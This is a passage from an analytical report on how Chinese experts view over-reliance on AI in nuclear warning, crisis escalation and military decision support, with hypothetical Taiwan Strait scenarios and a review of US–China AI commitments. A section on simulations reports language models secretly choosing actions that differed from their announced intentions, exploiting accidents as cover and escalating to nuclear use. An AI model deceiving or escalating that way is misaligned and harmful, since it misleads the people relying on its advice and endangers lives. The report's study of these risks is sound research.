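| Time left to decide without AI | 8 minutes | None |
| Assessment ready with AI | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
| Time left to decide with AI | 18 minutes | 2 minutes |

For the slower attack, AI gives leaders ten more minutes, as the optimists hope. For the faster one, perhaps from a submarine near the coast, leaders without AI would have to absorb the strike before responding. With AI, they would have two minutes to decide whether to respond before it lands. A false alarm that would once have passed harmlessly could therefore start a nuclear war, even though many people would count the added option as an improvement in capability.

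AI makes more deliberation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Leaders could use up the ten minutes they gain on the slower attack by letting more staff comment on the warning, or they could cut staff and still expect every decision within eight minutes.

Riding out an attack also makes Lu Chuanying's worry less serious. If leaders distrust a true warning and do nothing, the attack is catastrophic for the people it hits, but China can still retaliate as long as enough of its weapons survive.

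### The fear for China's own missiles

Many Chinese experts doubt that enough of China's nuclear forces would survive an attack for China to retaliate. They fear that American AI could work well enough to find those forces and help destroy them. Over-reliance is a separate concern, about the danger of depending on Chinese AI that works badly.

Ding and Jiang (2025) argue in *The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* that American military AI makes a pre-emptive nuclear strike more likely. Yuan cites them when describing the fear that American surveillance could locate Chinese launch facilities on land and at sea, exposing them to precise long-range strikes. AI could also improve American missile defences, which would have fewer missiles to intercept after such strikes.

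Chen and Zhu had already pointed out that American AI could weaken the credibility of China's retaliation without finding every launcher. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers with one warhead each, and American defences could stop eight warheads. If the United States found and destroyed half of the launchers, 42 warheads would still get through. If AI helped it destroy 90, only two would. A reckless American president might then be tempted to attack, or Chinese leaders might at least fear that.

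Submarines are harder to find, but China operates only six of its Jin-class missile submarines, against 14 American Ohio-class boats. Richter cites a December 2024 article by a scholar at Beijing's University of International Relations. The scholar says researchers are studying the danger from AI because China has fewer submarines than other nuclear powers and they perform worse. The scholar is probably Yang Zhirui, whose article has the same date and a nearly identical journal title. Cheap underwater drones could watch the narrow waters that submarines must pass through, then follow the submarines. Chinese analysts are also interested in China using such drones.

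In a PLA Daily article of 20 July 2021, Xu Lin, Lo Bingchi and Fan Huafeng warned that enemies could mislead an AI model by choosing what to show it. They also warned that drone swarms could get through layered air defences, strike first and give the attacker "unilaterally assured destruction", meaning that only one side could still destroy the other. The swarms' targets could include missile launchers, command links and early-warning systems.

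Jia and Wang were less worried and expected nuclear stability to survive AI. Richter cites a 2020 article, probably theirs, which argues that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy reinforced silos and have a shorter range than ballistic missiles. It adds that mobile launchers can hide in mountain caves and that no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to cover the oceans. Yuan also finds that Chinese experts are generally confident that overall stability can last, partly because nuclear states protect their retaliatory forces so carefully.

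These arguments are convincing about silos and submarines, but less so about radar antennas and communication masts, which a small drone could well damage. An attacker who destroyed enough of these might leave China's leaders unable to see what was happening, even with their missiles intact. An AI system trained on data from all the sensors would then receive data only from those that remained.

Fear of American AI also gives China a reason to depend more on its own. If Chinese leaders believe that only two of their warheads would get through after an American first strike, they may think waiting is too risky. To launch on warning, they would need to process sensor data within minutes. Richter argues that China's move towards this posture gives it more reason to use AI to do so. Chen and Zhu warned that leaders would feel more pressure to strike first, and that an arms race could force countries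 to deploy unsafe AI.

Beijing can't inspect American AI software, so it may plan for the worst. Even if that AI could find only a third of China's launchers, it could still push China towards a faster and more automated warning system. Chinese officers might then over-rely on this system, which their leaders would have adopted because they overestimated American AI.

China can protect its ability to retaliate in ways that don't require faster warning. Chen and Zhu suggest strengthening missile silos against a first strike, and Yuan mentions concealment and redundancy. If China could keep 50 of the 100 launchers in the example safe, it would gain far more from waiting to see whether an alarm was real than from launching a few minutes earlier. Strong silos and extra launchers are expensive, but their protection doesn't depend on correctly identifying a missile in a blurred satellite image.

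Chen and Zhu also suggest attacking an enemy's detection devices and using deception to hide Chinese forces. They admit the contest could lead to accidental escalation. Suppose China sends 30 decoy launchers out of garrison to confuse American satellites. An American model might classify the decoys as real and generate a warning that China was preparing to attack, and an American officer would have to decide whether to trust that warning.

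## How could over-reliance widen a crisis or a conventional war?

Over-reliance on AI could turn an accident at sea into a war if each side acts on its software's interpretation of the other's behaviour before anyone has checked it. Nearly all Chinese defence experts who write about AI and escalation expect AI to make escalation harder to control. Their view contradicts older PLA theory, which holds that China can manage a crisis and even benefit from one. AI models have often been quick to escalate in simulations, but the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the simulation, and they are weak evidence of whether a human commander would follow a model's advice.

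### War control

PLA writers usually speak of "war control" or "war situation control" rather than "escalation control". The idea is that a well-prepared commander can decide how far a conflict goes and when it stops. Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, explains that Chinese military theorists see a crisis as a chance to "seize opportunities", and that official PLA guidance from 2013 describes measured escalation as useful for achieving political goals. For example, Beijing might respond to an American arms sale to Taiwan by sending patrols a little closer to the island each day, expecting to stop once Taipei or Washington gives way.

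This works only if planners can predict what the other side will do. Kaufman finds in *Planning for Escalation* that Chinese civilian and military writers have been confident for two decades that planners can forecast and calculate the course of a crisis. They believe planners can do this by evaluating every possible action with quantitative methods, which would also eliminate human error. Kaufman describes PLA planners as more averse to uncertainty than to risk, so they might accept a dangerous plan if they thought they knew the odds.

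Planners who believe that a crisis can be calculated will be inclined to trust the calculations of AI decision-support software, so the theory of war control could itself encourage over-reliance. Kaufman also finds little recognition in these writings that an opponent may misread a step the PLA considers calming. It is unclear how PLA officers would handle a situation they had not evaluated in advance. For example, their software might have compared 10,000 American responses to a closer patrol without including one from a captain whose radar has failed.

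According to Bresnick, Chinese views of war situation control have become more cautious in recent years, and theorists are less sure that Beijing could control a nuclear escalation than a conventional one.

### What Chinese experts expect

Bresnick reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future warfare, and almost all that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control. Experts at NUDT wrote that large-scale military use of AI would "further increase the uncertainty and uncontrollability of crisis outbreaks and escalations". PLA Air Force scholars wrote that AI systems would "aggravate the uncontrollable degree" of crises. Others feared that autonomous systems could push the two sides towards "infinite escalation".

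The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Bresnick doesn't say how many of the articles discussed escalation, and authors who raise the subject are probably the ones who already worry about it. He also warns that none of the articles is authoritative PLA guidance, and he sees no sign that Beijing will soon change its official approach. But most of the authors worked for the PLA or the defence industry, so they contradicted the established theory despite having some reason to defend it.

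Many of these fears concern weapons that act without human approval rather than officers who trust advice too readily. But the experts also worry about the pace of AI-enabled operations and about systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, and both problems affect a commander who uses AI only for recommendations.

### A clash in the Taiwan Strait

In a hypothetical example, a Chinese frigate and a surveillance drone follow an American destroyer through the Taiwan Strait. Both navies have software that assesses threats within seconds, and each has cut the time its officers spend checking those assessments because it assumes the other has done the same.

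| Minute | What happens | How the other side's software reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Interference cuts the drone's control link, and it turns towards the destroyer | An attack drone on its final approach |
| 1 | The destroyer shoots down the drone | An unprovoked attack, probably the first of several |
| 4 | The frigate turns on its fire-control radar as a precaution | A missile launch within two minutes |
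| 6 | The destroyer fires at the frigate | The start of an attack on China's fleet |
| 7 | The frigate and shore batteries fire back | The start of a war |

Leaders in both capitals get their first full reports at minute 25, and neither includes the lost control link. An officer approved every shot, and each approval was reasonable given what was on his screen.

This kind of escalation needs several failures in a row, so how well people check the software matters a great deal. In the example, officers make four decisions: to shoot down the drone, turn on the radar, fire at the frigate and fire back. If they had an even chance of stopping at each one, all four steps would happen about one time in 16. If they trusted the software so much that their chance of stopping fell to 10 per cent, all four would happen about two times in three. The calculation treats the decisions as independent, which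 is probably too optimistic, because officers who have just been shot at are more likely to believe the next warning.

Leaders could learn of events late under either command system the PLA is debating. RAND's *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (2026) describes PLA researchers who favour mission command, in which officers receive a goal and choose how to reach it. Beijing prefers centralised political control. Under mission command, the frigate's captain could open fire before Beijing knew about the drone. Under central control, he would have to ask permission, and headquarters staff who received thirty such requests at once would be tempted to let software summarise them. The leader would then depend on much the same assessment that misled the captain.

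Past crises have moved more slowly. China cut off military channels after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and did not answer the American defence secretary's calls about a Chinese balloon in 2023. Neither dispute led to fighting, but both governments had days to think.

### Rushing untested systems into service

Some of the experts Bresnick cites fear that a race for military AI will lead countries to deploy systems before testing them properly, and that a malfunction could then cause "uncontrolled conflict escalation". Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, an article on AI in American military strategy, expect American adoption of AI to push other countries into similar changes and sharpen great-power competition. Ding and Jiang add that AI makes each side's weapons less transparent and harder to regulate. They still urge China to greatly improve its own intelligentized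 forces, though their reasons could equally support an American buildup in response to China.

Officers are more likely to over-rely on an untested system because nobody can tell them when to doubt it. Suppose a navy skips testing its threat-assessment software under heavy jamming so that it can have the software a year early. Its crews will not know that the software mistakes drones with lost control links for attackers, and they may first discover the error while operating in the Taiwan Strait.

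Chinese authors often see this danger in other countries' AI. Ding and Jiang and Liu and Li all write about the United States. Wu Qiong (2025) argues in *俄罗斯人工智能军事化的新进展、动因及安全影响* that Russia's military AI raises the risk of an accidental war with the United States and NATO. These authors may well be right, but their articles are weak evidence that anyone in China expects PLA officers to trust PLA software too much.

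### Shared conventional and nuclear systems

A conventional war could also threaten nuclear forces by accident if they depend on the same equipment as conventional forces, a situation specialists call entanglement. Yuan notes that AI used for non-nuclear tasks can become entangled with nuclear systems when they share command and communications platforms.

Suppose that during a war, American targeting software ranks a Chinese relay station first among its targets because the station sends orders to anti-ship missiles. The software has no record that the station also serves nuclear launch units. Staff officers check the target's location and the risk to civilians, find no mistake, and approve the strike. Chinese leaders then lose part of their nuclear command network and must decide whether the United States is about to attack their nuclear forces.

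The officers relied too much on a ranking that measured only the station's value in a naval battle. A rule that people must control every nuclear decision would not have helped, because the officers saw this as an ordinary conventional strike. The Arms Control Association similarly argues that tools that seem unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as image-recognition software or a language model that helps staff analyse a mission, can amplify the effects of other information that shapes nuclear decisions.

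It is hard to judge from public sources how far China's conventional and nuclear systems overlap. If the American report behind Saalman's survey is right, joint theatre command posts would pass on nuclear warnings but probably not nuclear orders, so the greater danger may be that Beijing receives wrong information about an attack. After a week of trusting software's estimates in a naval war, officers at a theatre command post might trust it just as readily when handling a nuclear warning.

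### Could better information calm a crisis?

AI could also have stopped the clash in the Taiwan Strait at the start. Software trained on thousands of drone flights is more likely than a tired officer to recognise the path of a drone with a broken control link, and it might have prompted the destroyer's crew to move aside and wait.

Of the Chinese experts, Jia and Wang are the most clearly optimistic about AI's wider effects. They argue that it will strengthen the conventional deterrence of major powers and help preserve a fragile strategic balance between them. They also expect AI to encourage decentralised networks of forces that are more flexible and harder to destroy. Forces that can survive the loss of a command ship have less reason to shoot first. But decentralisation also lets more people, and perhaps more machines, act without approval from a leader who wants to contain the crisis.

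Information is most likely to calm a crisis when both sides have it and believe it. If the Chinese navy alone knew the drone had malfunctioned, it would have to convince the Americans, who might reasonably suspect a trick.

Horowitz lists several ways AI could cause instability, including machine miscalculation, accidents, speed and the loss of points at which people can halt escalation. He also thinks AI's effect on stability may change as armed forces learn about it and gain experience with it. For example, crews that had seen their software misjudge fifty drones in training would probably handle the next drone better than crews that had seen only its successes.

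### AI models in simulated crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed of the recent simulations, in which three language models led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on Cold War rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and each model chose without seeing its opponent's choice for that turn.

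Payne also built in accidents. A nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming more severe than the model had chosen, and only that model received information about the accident.

The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games and threatened strategic nuclear strikes in 76 per cent. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95 per cent figure for threats, but Payne gives it for actual use. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, though the models sometimes reduced the level of violence.

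Accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and some models tried to exploit their own accidents. One reasoned that its opponent would mistake an accident for a deliberate move, which gave it cover for some nuclear posturing. A navy that lost control of a drone might likewise let its rival think the drone's approach was intentional.

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most when a scenario had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a time limit. The deadline limited the number of turns, not the time to think, so the result doesn't show how a model would behave with six minutes to decide. But it suggests that a model's good record could mislead its users. A headquarters that consulted the model about routine incidents for a year would see mostly cautious advice, and might trust it completely by the time a real defeat was approaching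 and the advice changed.

### Why the models escalated

The rules of Payne's game gave the models a good reason to escalate. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and it gained more when the gap between the two actions was bigger. Both sides lost forces in heavy fighting, but a side that made concessions while its opponent attacked would lose territory and eventually the game. All-out nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it on the same turn.

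League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found much less escalation in a game without a set goal. Their AI players represented two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute. At first the players found ways out of the crisis, although they carried out some nuclear demonstrations. They again avoided war after one country received new tactical nuclear weapons, and used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and their players wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu.

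Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect that the models fail to de-escalate because of the texts they were trained on. The classic works on nuclear strategy are largely about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Training sets rarely include the private discussions in which officials doubt those threats.

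The goal that a military staff gives its software could itself widen a crisis. The staff would normally specify a goal such as keeping American ships out of the Taiwan Strait, and might not add that avoiding a war mattered more.

Other experiments have had mixed results. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) compared a human team and an AI team in a Taiwan Strait game. The human players kept escalating to show that they would confront China, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the conflict. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The first version of the study reported considerable agreement between the models and the experts, but Payne cites a later version as finding that the models were significantly more aggressive.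 Both findings could be true if the models matched the experts on most decisions and were more aggressive on the rest.

No Chinese team appears to have published a comparable experiment on escalation. The disputed Libya simulation from a PLA university was about predicting an opponent's moves, not whether a model would start a wider war. The closest evidence is American. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, argues that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, show worrying escalatory tendencies in national security settings. A military version with different training and instructions might behave otherwise. League and Dawson ask whether a model would escalate more or less if its user wrote in Mandarin.

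### From models to commanders

Panda and Reddie stress that games between AI models produce data about the models, not about the people who would make the decisions in a war. Payne himself told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). He is concerned that models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions.

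Over-reliance depends on what those strategists do with the advice. Suppose one model recommends a reckless strike in half of all crises, but officers follow that advice one time in 20. A second model recommends such a strike in one crisis in 20, but its officers trust it more and follow that advice half the time. Each model would lead to a reckless strike in one crisis in 40, but only the first would look dangerous in a test like Payne's, because it gives bad advice more often.

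In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach considers automation bias and complacency among human users even more troubling than the models' escalatory tendencies. Researchers could study this bias and complacency by giving 150 teams of officers the same simulated Taiwan crisis. Fifty teams would have an AI adviser that favoured escalation, fifty would have one that favoured restraint, and fifty would have none. If the teams with the adviser that favoured escalation ordered more strikes than the teams with no adviser, the adviser would be the likely cause. The West Point experiment randomised advice similarly, but its cadets only had to identify aircraft.

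Even that experiment would leave some doubt, since human players also behave differently in games. League and Dawson note that wargames give players a strong bias towards action, and no one dies when a team sinks a frigate in a game. The Arms Control Association says no current model or simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system during a real crisis. American officers would also be poor substitutes for those in a PLA headquarters, where a commander shares authority with a political commissar and may have spent his career being taught that wars can be calculated. Only the PLA could run the experiment with its own officers, and it would have little reason to publish the results.

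## What safeguards do Chinese experts propose, and what has Beijing committed to?

Chinese writers who worry about over-reliance on AI mostly want to limit machines to calculation and leave judgment to people. A few also want someone to verify the software's output before a commander acts on it. Beijing has promised that people will control weapons and, in an agreement with the United States, that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It has said much less about the software those people would use to understand what is happening.

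Chinese experts' proposals are harder to find than their complaints. Bresnick's survey gives the most detail on Chinese recommendations, but it leaves out workforce and operational concepts, where advice on training and procedure would probably appear. Named Chinese experts advocate dividing the work and verifying outputs, but the common-sense answer of drilling without AI is therefore hard to trace to any particular Chinese author.

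### Dividing the work

A PLA Daily article published on New Year's Eve 2024 argued that AI should enhance human agency without replacing it, which is a typical view of how to divide the work. Software would sort reports, count ships and run simulations, while the commander would judge what the enemy intends and decide how to respond.

This division should reduce over-reliance because the officer has to do some of the work himself. In the standoff at sea, the software might report eleven ships, four of them silent on the radio. The officer would then have to work out whether that means an attack, without seeing an estimate of 87 per cent that he could rely on.

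Even counting ships takes judgement. The software has to classify which radar contacts are ships and which ships are warships, then select which warships to show the officer. If it leaves out a missile boat because it looks like a trawler, even a careful officer will be working from an inaccurate picture.

PLA writers also disagree about who should do the judging. Yuan, drawing on a June 2022 article in PLA Daily, lists better "battlefield judgement" among the benefits that AI could bring the PLA. The newspaper has therefore published arguments both for commanders keeping their agency and for handing some of their judgement to software. An officer with six minutes to decide will want the system's interpretation more than its count, and a headquarters that bought the system to save time will be under pressure to provide that interpretation.

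A stricter version limits which tasks AI may do. The PLA could, for example, allow it to schedule fuel deliveries and search archives but forbid it to predict attacks or recommend strikes. A big advantage of such a rule is that it doesn't depend on tired officers staying alert.

It would be easier to enforce for older software than for language models. A program that recognises ships can't estimate an admiral's intentions, but an officer who has a language model to summarise reports can also ask it whether the enemy is about to attack. The American analyst whose chatbot wrongly linked a Chinese vessel to a nuclear programme was also using a general tool for a question it couldn't answer reliably. The PLA could block or log such questions, though officers who found the answers useful would probably look for ways to get around a block.

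### Teaching officers to challenge the software

In 2021, China told other governments that operators of military AI need training, and this has been part of its official position since. The content of that training matters because, in Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country experiment, people who knew a little about AI deferred to it more than people who knew almost nothing, so a two-day course on how neural networks work could make officers trust AI more.

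Practice with software that is sometimes wrong would probably help more. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of guns into X-ray images of passengers' bags to see whether screeners notice. If a threat-assessment system makes one mistake in every 200 assessments and an officer handles ten a day, he will see a mistake about once every 20 working days. If instructors add one false assessment a day, he will see about 21 mistakes in the same period, and his superiors will learn how many of the planted ones he catches.

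The PLA could run this training in rehearsals and war games, where Chinese writers want to use AI. But officers would learn to spot the kinds of mistake that instructors think of, and an enemy would try to cause different ones. Instructors would also have to keep planted warnings out of real operations, because a fake missile alert in a live command post could start a war.

Training won't do much if overriding the software can still end an officer's career. A military that wanted officers to object would have to protect those who did so for good reasons but turned out to be wrong. That would be hard for any military, and perhaps harder for one undergoing a purge.

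### Independent checks

Zhang Xianzhe recommends that AI systems cross-check each other. A headquarters could also use human checkers, but they would cost more, and their value would depend on whether they have evidence that didn't pass through the same software.

One simple procedure is to require an officer to write down his own estimate before he sees the machine's, as Horowitz and Kahn's participants in effect did. He can then compare the two and see any disagreement. But if software chose the reports he read, his own estimate may contain the same error.

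A separate checking team avoids some of this, though it can't check everything. If the software produces 400 assessments a day, and two checkers are always on duty and need half an hour for each one, they can check 96, or about a quarter. They could start with the assessments that recommend force, and on a quiet day they would have time for all of those. In a crisis, the software might produce 60 of those in an hour, and the checkers would finish only four in that time.

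A commander could require two independent sources before any strike, no matter how little time there was. This would prevent many attacks based on false alarms, but it would delay the response to some real threats, which at sea could lead to the loss of ships and lives. The rule is easier to defend for nuclear retaliation, because a country whose weapons can survive an attack loses much less by waiting.

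### Practising without AI

Regular drills with the software switched off, perhaps once a month, would let officers keep the skills they need to question its output. The drills would also help staff cope if a cyberattack disabled the system.

A commander may dislike such drills because his unit will look slower and less accurate, but staffing is the bigger obstacle. If software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, as an American corps's experience with Maven suggested, those 20 can't do the same work by hand however often they practise. The drills would still be useful for showing the army which tasks it could no longer do without the software.

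Some Chinese experts would also use AI outside military command to reduce nuclear danger. Saalman notes that Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng thought it could help supervise and verify nuclear facilities during disarmament, and that Zhang Dongdong thought more efficient reviews of nuclear arsenals would strengthen arms control agreements. If arsenals were smaller and better understood, a mistake would do less harm. But inspectors can over-rely on software too, for instance if they open only two of 200 sealed containers because it classified them all as containing no warheads.

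### Beijing's promises

China's early AI policy barely addressed these problems. According to Saalman, the 2017 national plan mentioned nuclear matters only in connection with security at nuclear power plants.

In December 2021 China submitted a position paper on military AI to members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The paper called on countries to keep "relevant weapon systems" under human control, to treat people as ultimately responsible, and to train operators. In 2023 China's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for AI in general, again urged countries to develop military AI responsibly.

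Beijing made its most specific commitment in November 2024, when Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two governments also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Neither defined human control or set up a way to verify the other's compliance.

In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China went back to the phrase "relevant weapon systems" and did not repeat the nuclear wording. Saalman takes this as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and could change. That is a reasonable worry, but "relevant weapon systems" may include nuclear weapons, and a government can leave an agreement with Washington out of a general white paper without giving it up.

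The change in wording matters more because Xi agreed in 2024 on human control of a decision, while the white paper concerns human control of weapons. An officer can have complete control of a missile and still fire it because he believes a false warning.

In March 2026 the defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin criticised the American military's use of AI. He objected to algorithms having power over life and death and to AI having too much influence on decisions about war. The second objection is closer to a concern about over-reliance than anything in the earlier Chinese statements. But Jiang did not say how much influence would be too much or announce a limit for the PLA.

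Xi met Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Taken literally, this is the broadest of the Chinese statements, because it covers decision support as well as weapons. It is also the least specific, and Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions.

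The American account is more specific. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said variously that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

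These versions differ in scope, since "any military decisions" covers far more than the launch of a major operation. But an officer who reads the software's recommendation for five seconds and approves it would satisfy all of them, because he is involved and the machine has not acted alone.

The agreement also did not appear in any written statement after the talks, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) Official readouts are selective, so Beijing's silence doesn't show that Bessent was wrong. But if the two governments later disagree about what Xi accepted, they will have no agreed text to consult.

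### What the wording leaves out

Other governments have written texts that deal more directly with AI advice. In 2023, the United States issued a political declaration on military AI that calls on states to train the people who use or approve such systems, to reduce the risk of automation bias. The "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in Seoul calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on using nuclear weapons. China has supported neither text.

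| Statement | What it asks people to control or do | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Position paper, 2021 | Control relevant weapon systems; train operators | Its own text |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Train users to reduce automation bias | Not a supporter |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Control actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Did not endorse |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Agreed |
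| White paper, November 2025 | Control relevant weapon systems | Its own text |
| Shenzhen meeting, November 2026 | Take part in military decisions (Bessent); keep AI under control (Xinhua) | Agreed, but with no joint text on military decisions |

The Seoul and Lima statements were only two months apart. They differ mainly in the word "informing", which covers at least some of the work that comes before the order. Without that word, a leader could keep the promise while relying on AI for everything except the order itself.

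The phrase "relevant weapon systems" has a similar gap, because a program that ranks targets is probably not a weapon under the Tsinghua glossary's definition. Beijing could close much of it by saying that the phrase includes software that selects and describes targets for a weapon, but none of these statements does so.

The Chinese wording is stronger than the American in one respect, because it applies the same standard to nuclear and conventional weapons. Saalman explains that the United States uses "human control" for nuclear weapons but only "human judgement" for conventional ones, which could cause confusion over equipment that serves both. Read literally, the American wording would change the standard for a missile when its nuclear warhead was swapped for a conventional one. Saalman adds, however, that China's definition of human control is unclear, and that secrecy about nuclear command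 makes it hard to tell at which stages the standard would apply.

### The summits

China did not endorse the Seoul blueprint, which Saalman says 63 countries supported, or the text from the next REAIM summit, held in Spain in February 2026. Saalman also says China did not endorse the first summit's "Call to Action" in 2023. This looks like a mistake, because Reuters reported at the time that China had signed it. If Reuters is right, China endorsed a general appeal for responsible use but not the more detailed texts that followed.

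Beijing broadly argues that the United Nations should be the main place for making AI rules, so that all countries have a say, and that no group of countries should use such rules to hold others back. This isn't an unreasonable objection to texts that the United States and its allies did much to shape. But a government that prefers a UN treaty can still promise, on its own, to train its officers against automation bias.

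China's position in the UN weapons talks is also narrower than it sounds. Chinese diplomats have distinguished "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. A weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, works without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns to behave in ways people did not expect. According to Saalman, China insisted in 2024 that classifying weapons by acceptability requires a legal instrument. Critics reply that few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so a ban would constrain Beijing very little. The ban would also not cover systems that only give advice.

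The United States also declined to endorse the February 2026 text, so China's refusal no longer sets it apart from its main rival.

### The US–China dialogue

American and Chinese officials first held government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the talks did not become regular. Two years later, around Trump's state visit to China, Beijing confirmed that the two sides would hold a formal dialogue on AI governance. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology.

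China and the United States held the first session of their dialogue on AI in September 2026, during economic and trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The spokesman gave no details of what the two sides said. Trade talks are an unusual setting for discussing how officers should treat a missile warning, and the officials who have publicly described the dialogue come from treasury and commerce departments.

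After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that their statements are nearly the same, except that the White House calls the subject super intelligence and the Chinese government calls it AI. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", and the Chinese government expected it "in November 2026".

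It is unclear whether the US-China AI dialogue held its second round in Shenzhen. On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen nine days later, but neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor the public remarks by Trump and Bessent afterwards described a separate session of experts or officials.

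Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, though in September he had been reluctant to add any. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody has said what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. During the same trip, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

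Both governments would have to settle some basic points before the Shenzhen understanding could restrain anyone. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* lists two of them, which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. For the staff officer in the standoff at sea, enough participation might mean a minimum time to decide, or access to at least one report that the software did not produce. Monitoring would still be difficult because foreign inspectors, who can count missile silos in satellite images, have no similar way to see how long an officer spent reading a recommendation.

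Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council in Washington, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on AI recommendations. He also complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios together would be a modest task for the dialogue and wouldn't require either side to reveal its software.

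The incident channel could help in some emergencies, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes several American experts on what it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. He thinks each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says news of an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly.

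But officers might never use the channel to report a failure caused by over-reliance on AI. Suppose Chinese software mistakes an American drone with a broken control link for an attacker, and an officer approves a shot. Nobody has hacked anything, the software is working as designed, and a person made the decision. The officer would not know there was an AI incident to report, because he would still believe the drone was attacking him. The channel would be more useful if the Americans could use it to tell Beijing immediately that they had lost control of the drone, but Chinese officers would then have to decide whether to believe the Americans or their own software.

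## How do the worries sit alongside the official push for AI advantage?

Chinese leaders have urged the PLA to adopt AI faster since 2017, and hardly any of the experts who warn about the technology want the PLA to stop adopting it. Most of the experts' warnings can be read as advice on how to build AI that works. Warnings about commanders who trust AI too readily are harder to read that way, because better software can make that problem worse.

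### The official goals

Decision support was an official aim of China's push for military AI from the beginning. The government's 2017 national AI plan listed "command and decision-making" first among the military uses of AI. A few months later, in his report to the Party congress, Xi told the PLA to speed up intelligentization. In his report to the 2022 congress, he called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities".

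Under the 14th Five-Year Plan (2021–2025), the military was to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", in the translation Bresnick quotes. "Integrated" means that the PLA should start each stage without waiting to finish the one before. For example, a navy could install software that predicts enemy movements while its gunnery records are still on paper.

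China adopted its 15th five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, in March 2026. *China's new five-year plan reinforces PLA shift to 'intelligentised' warfare* (Nishanth P, 2026) describes it as continuing in the same direction. *China unveils five-year plan to 'dominate' AI, tech race* (Daily Sabah, 2026) reports that Beijing now treats technological dominance as a core goal of national security. But *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* (Jamestown Foundation) points out that the defence chapter repeats years-old policies, which suggests that earlier reforms had limited effect.

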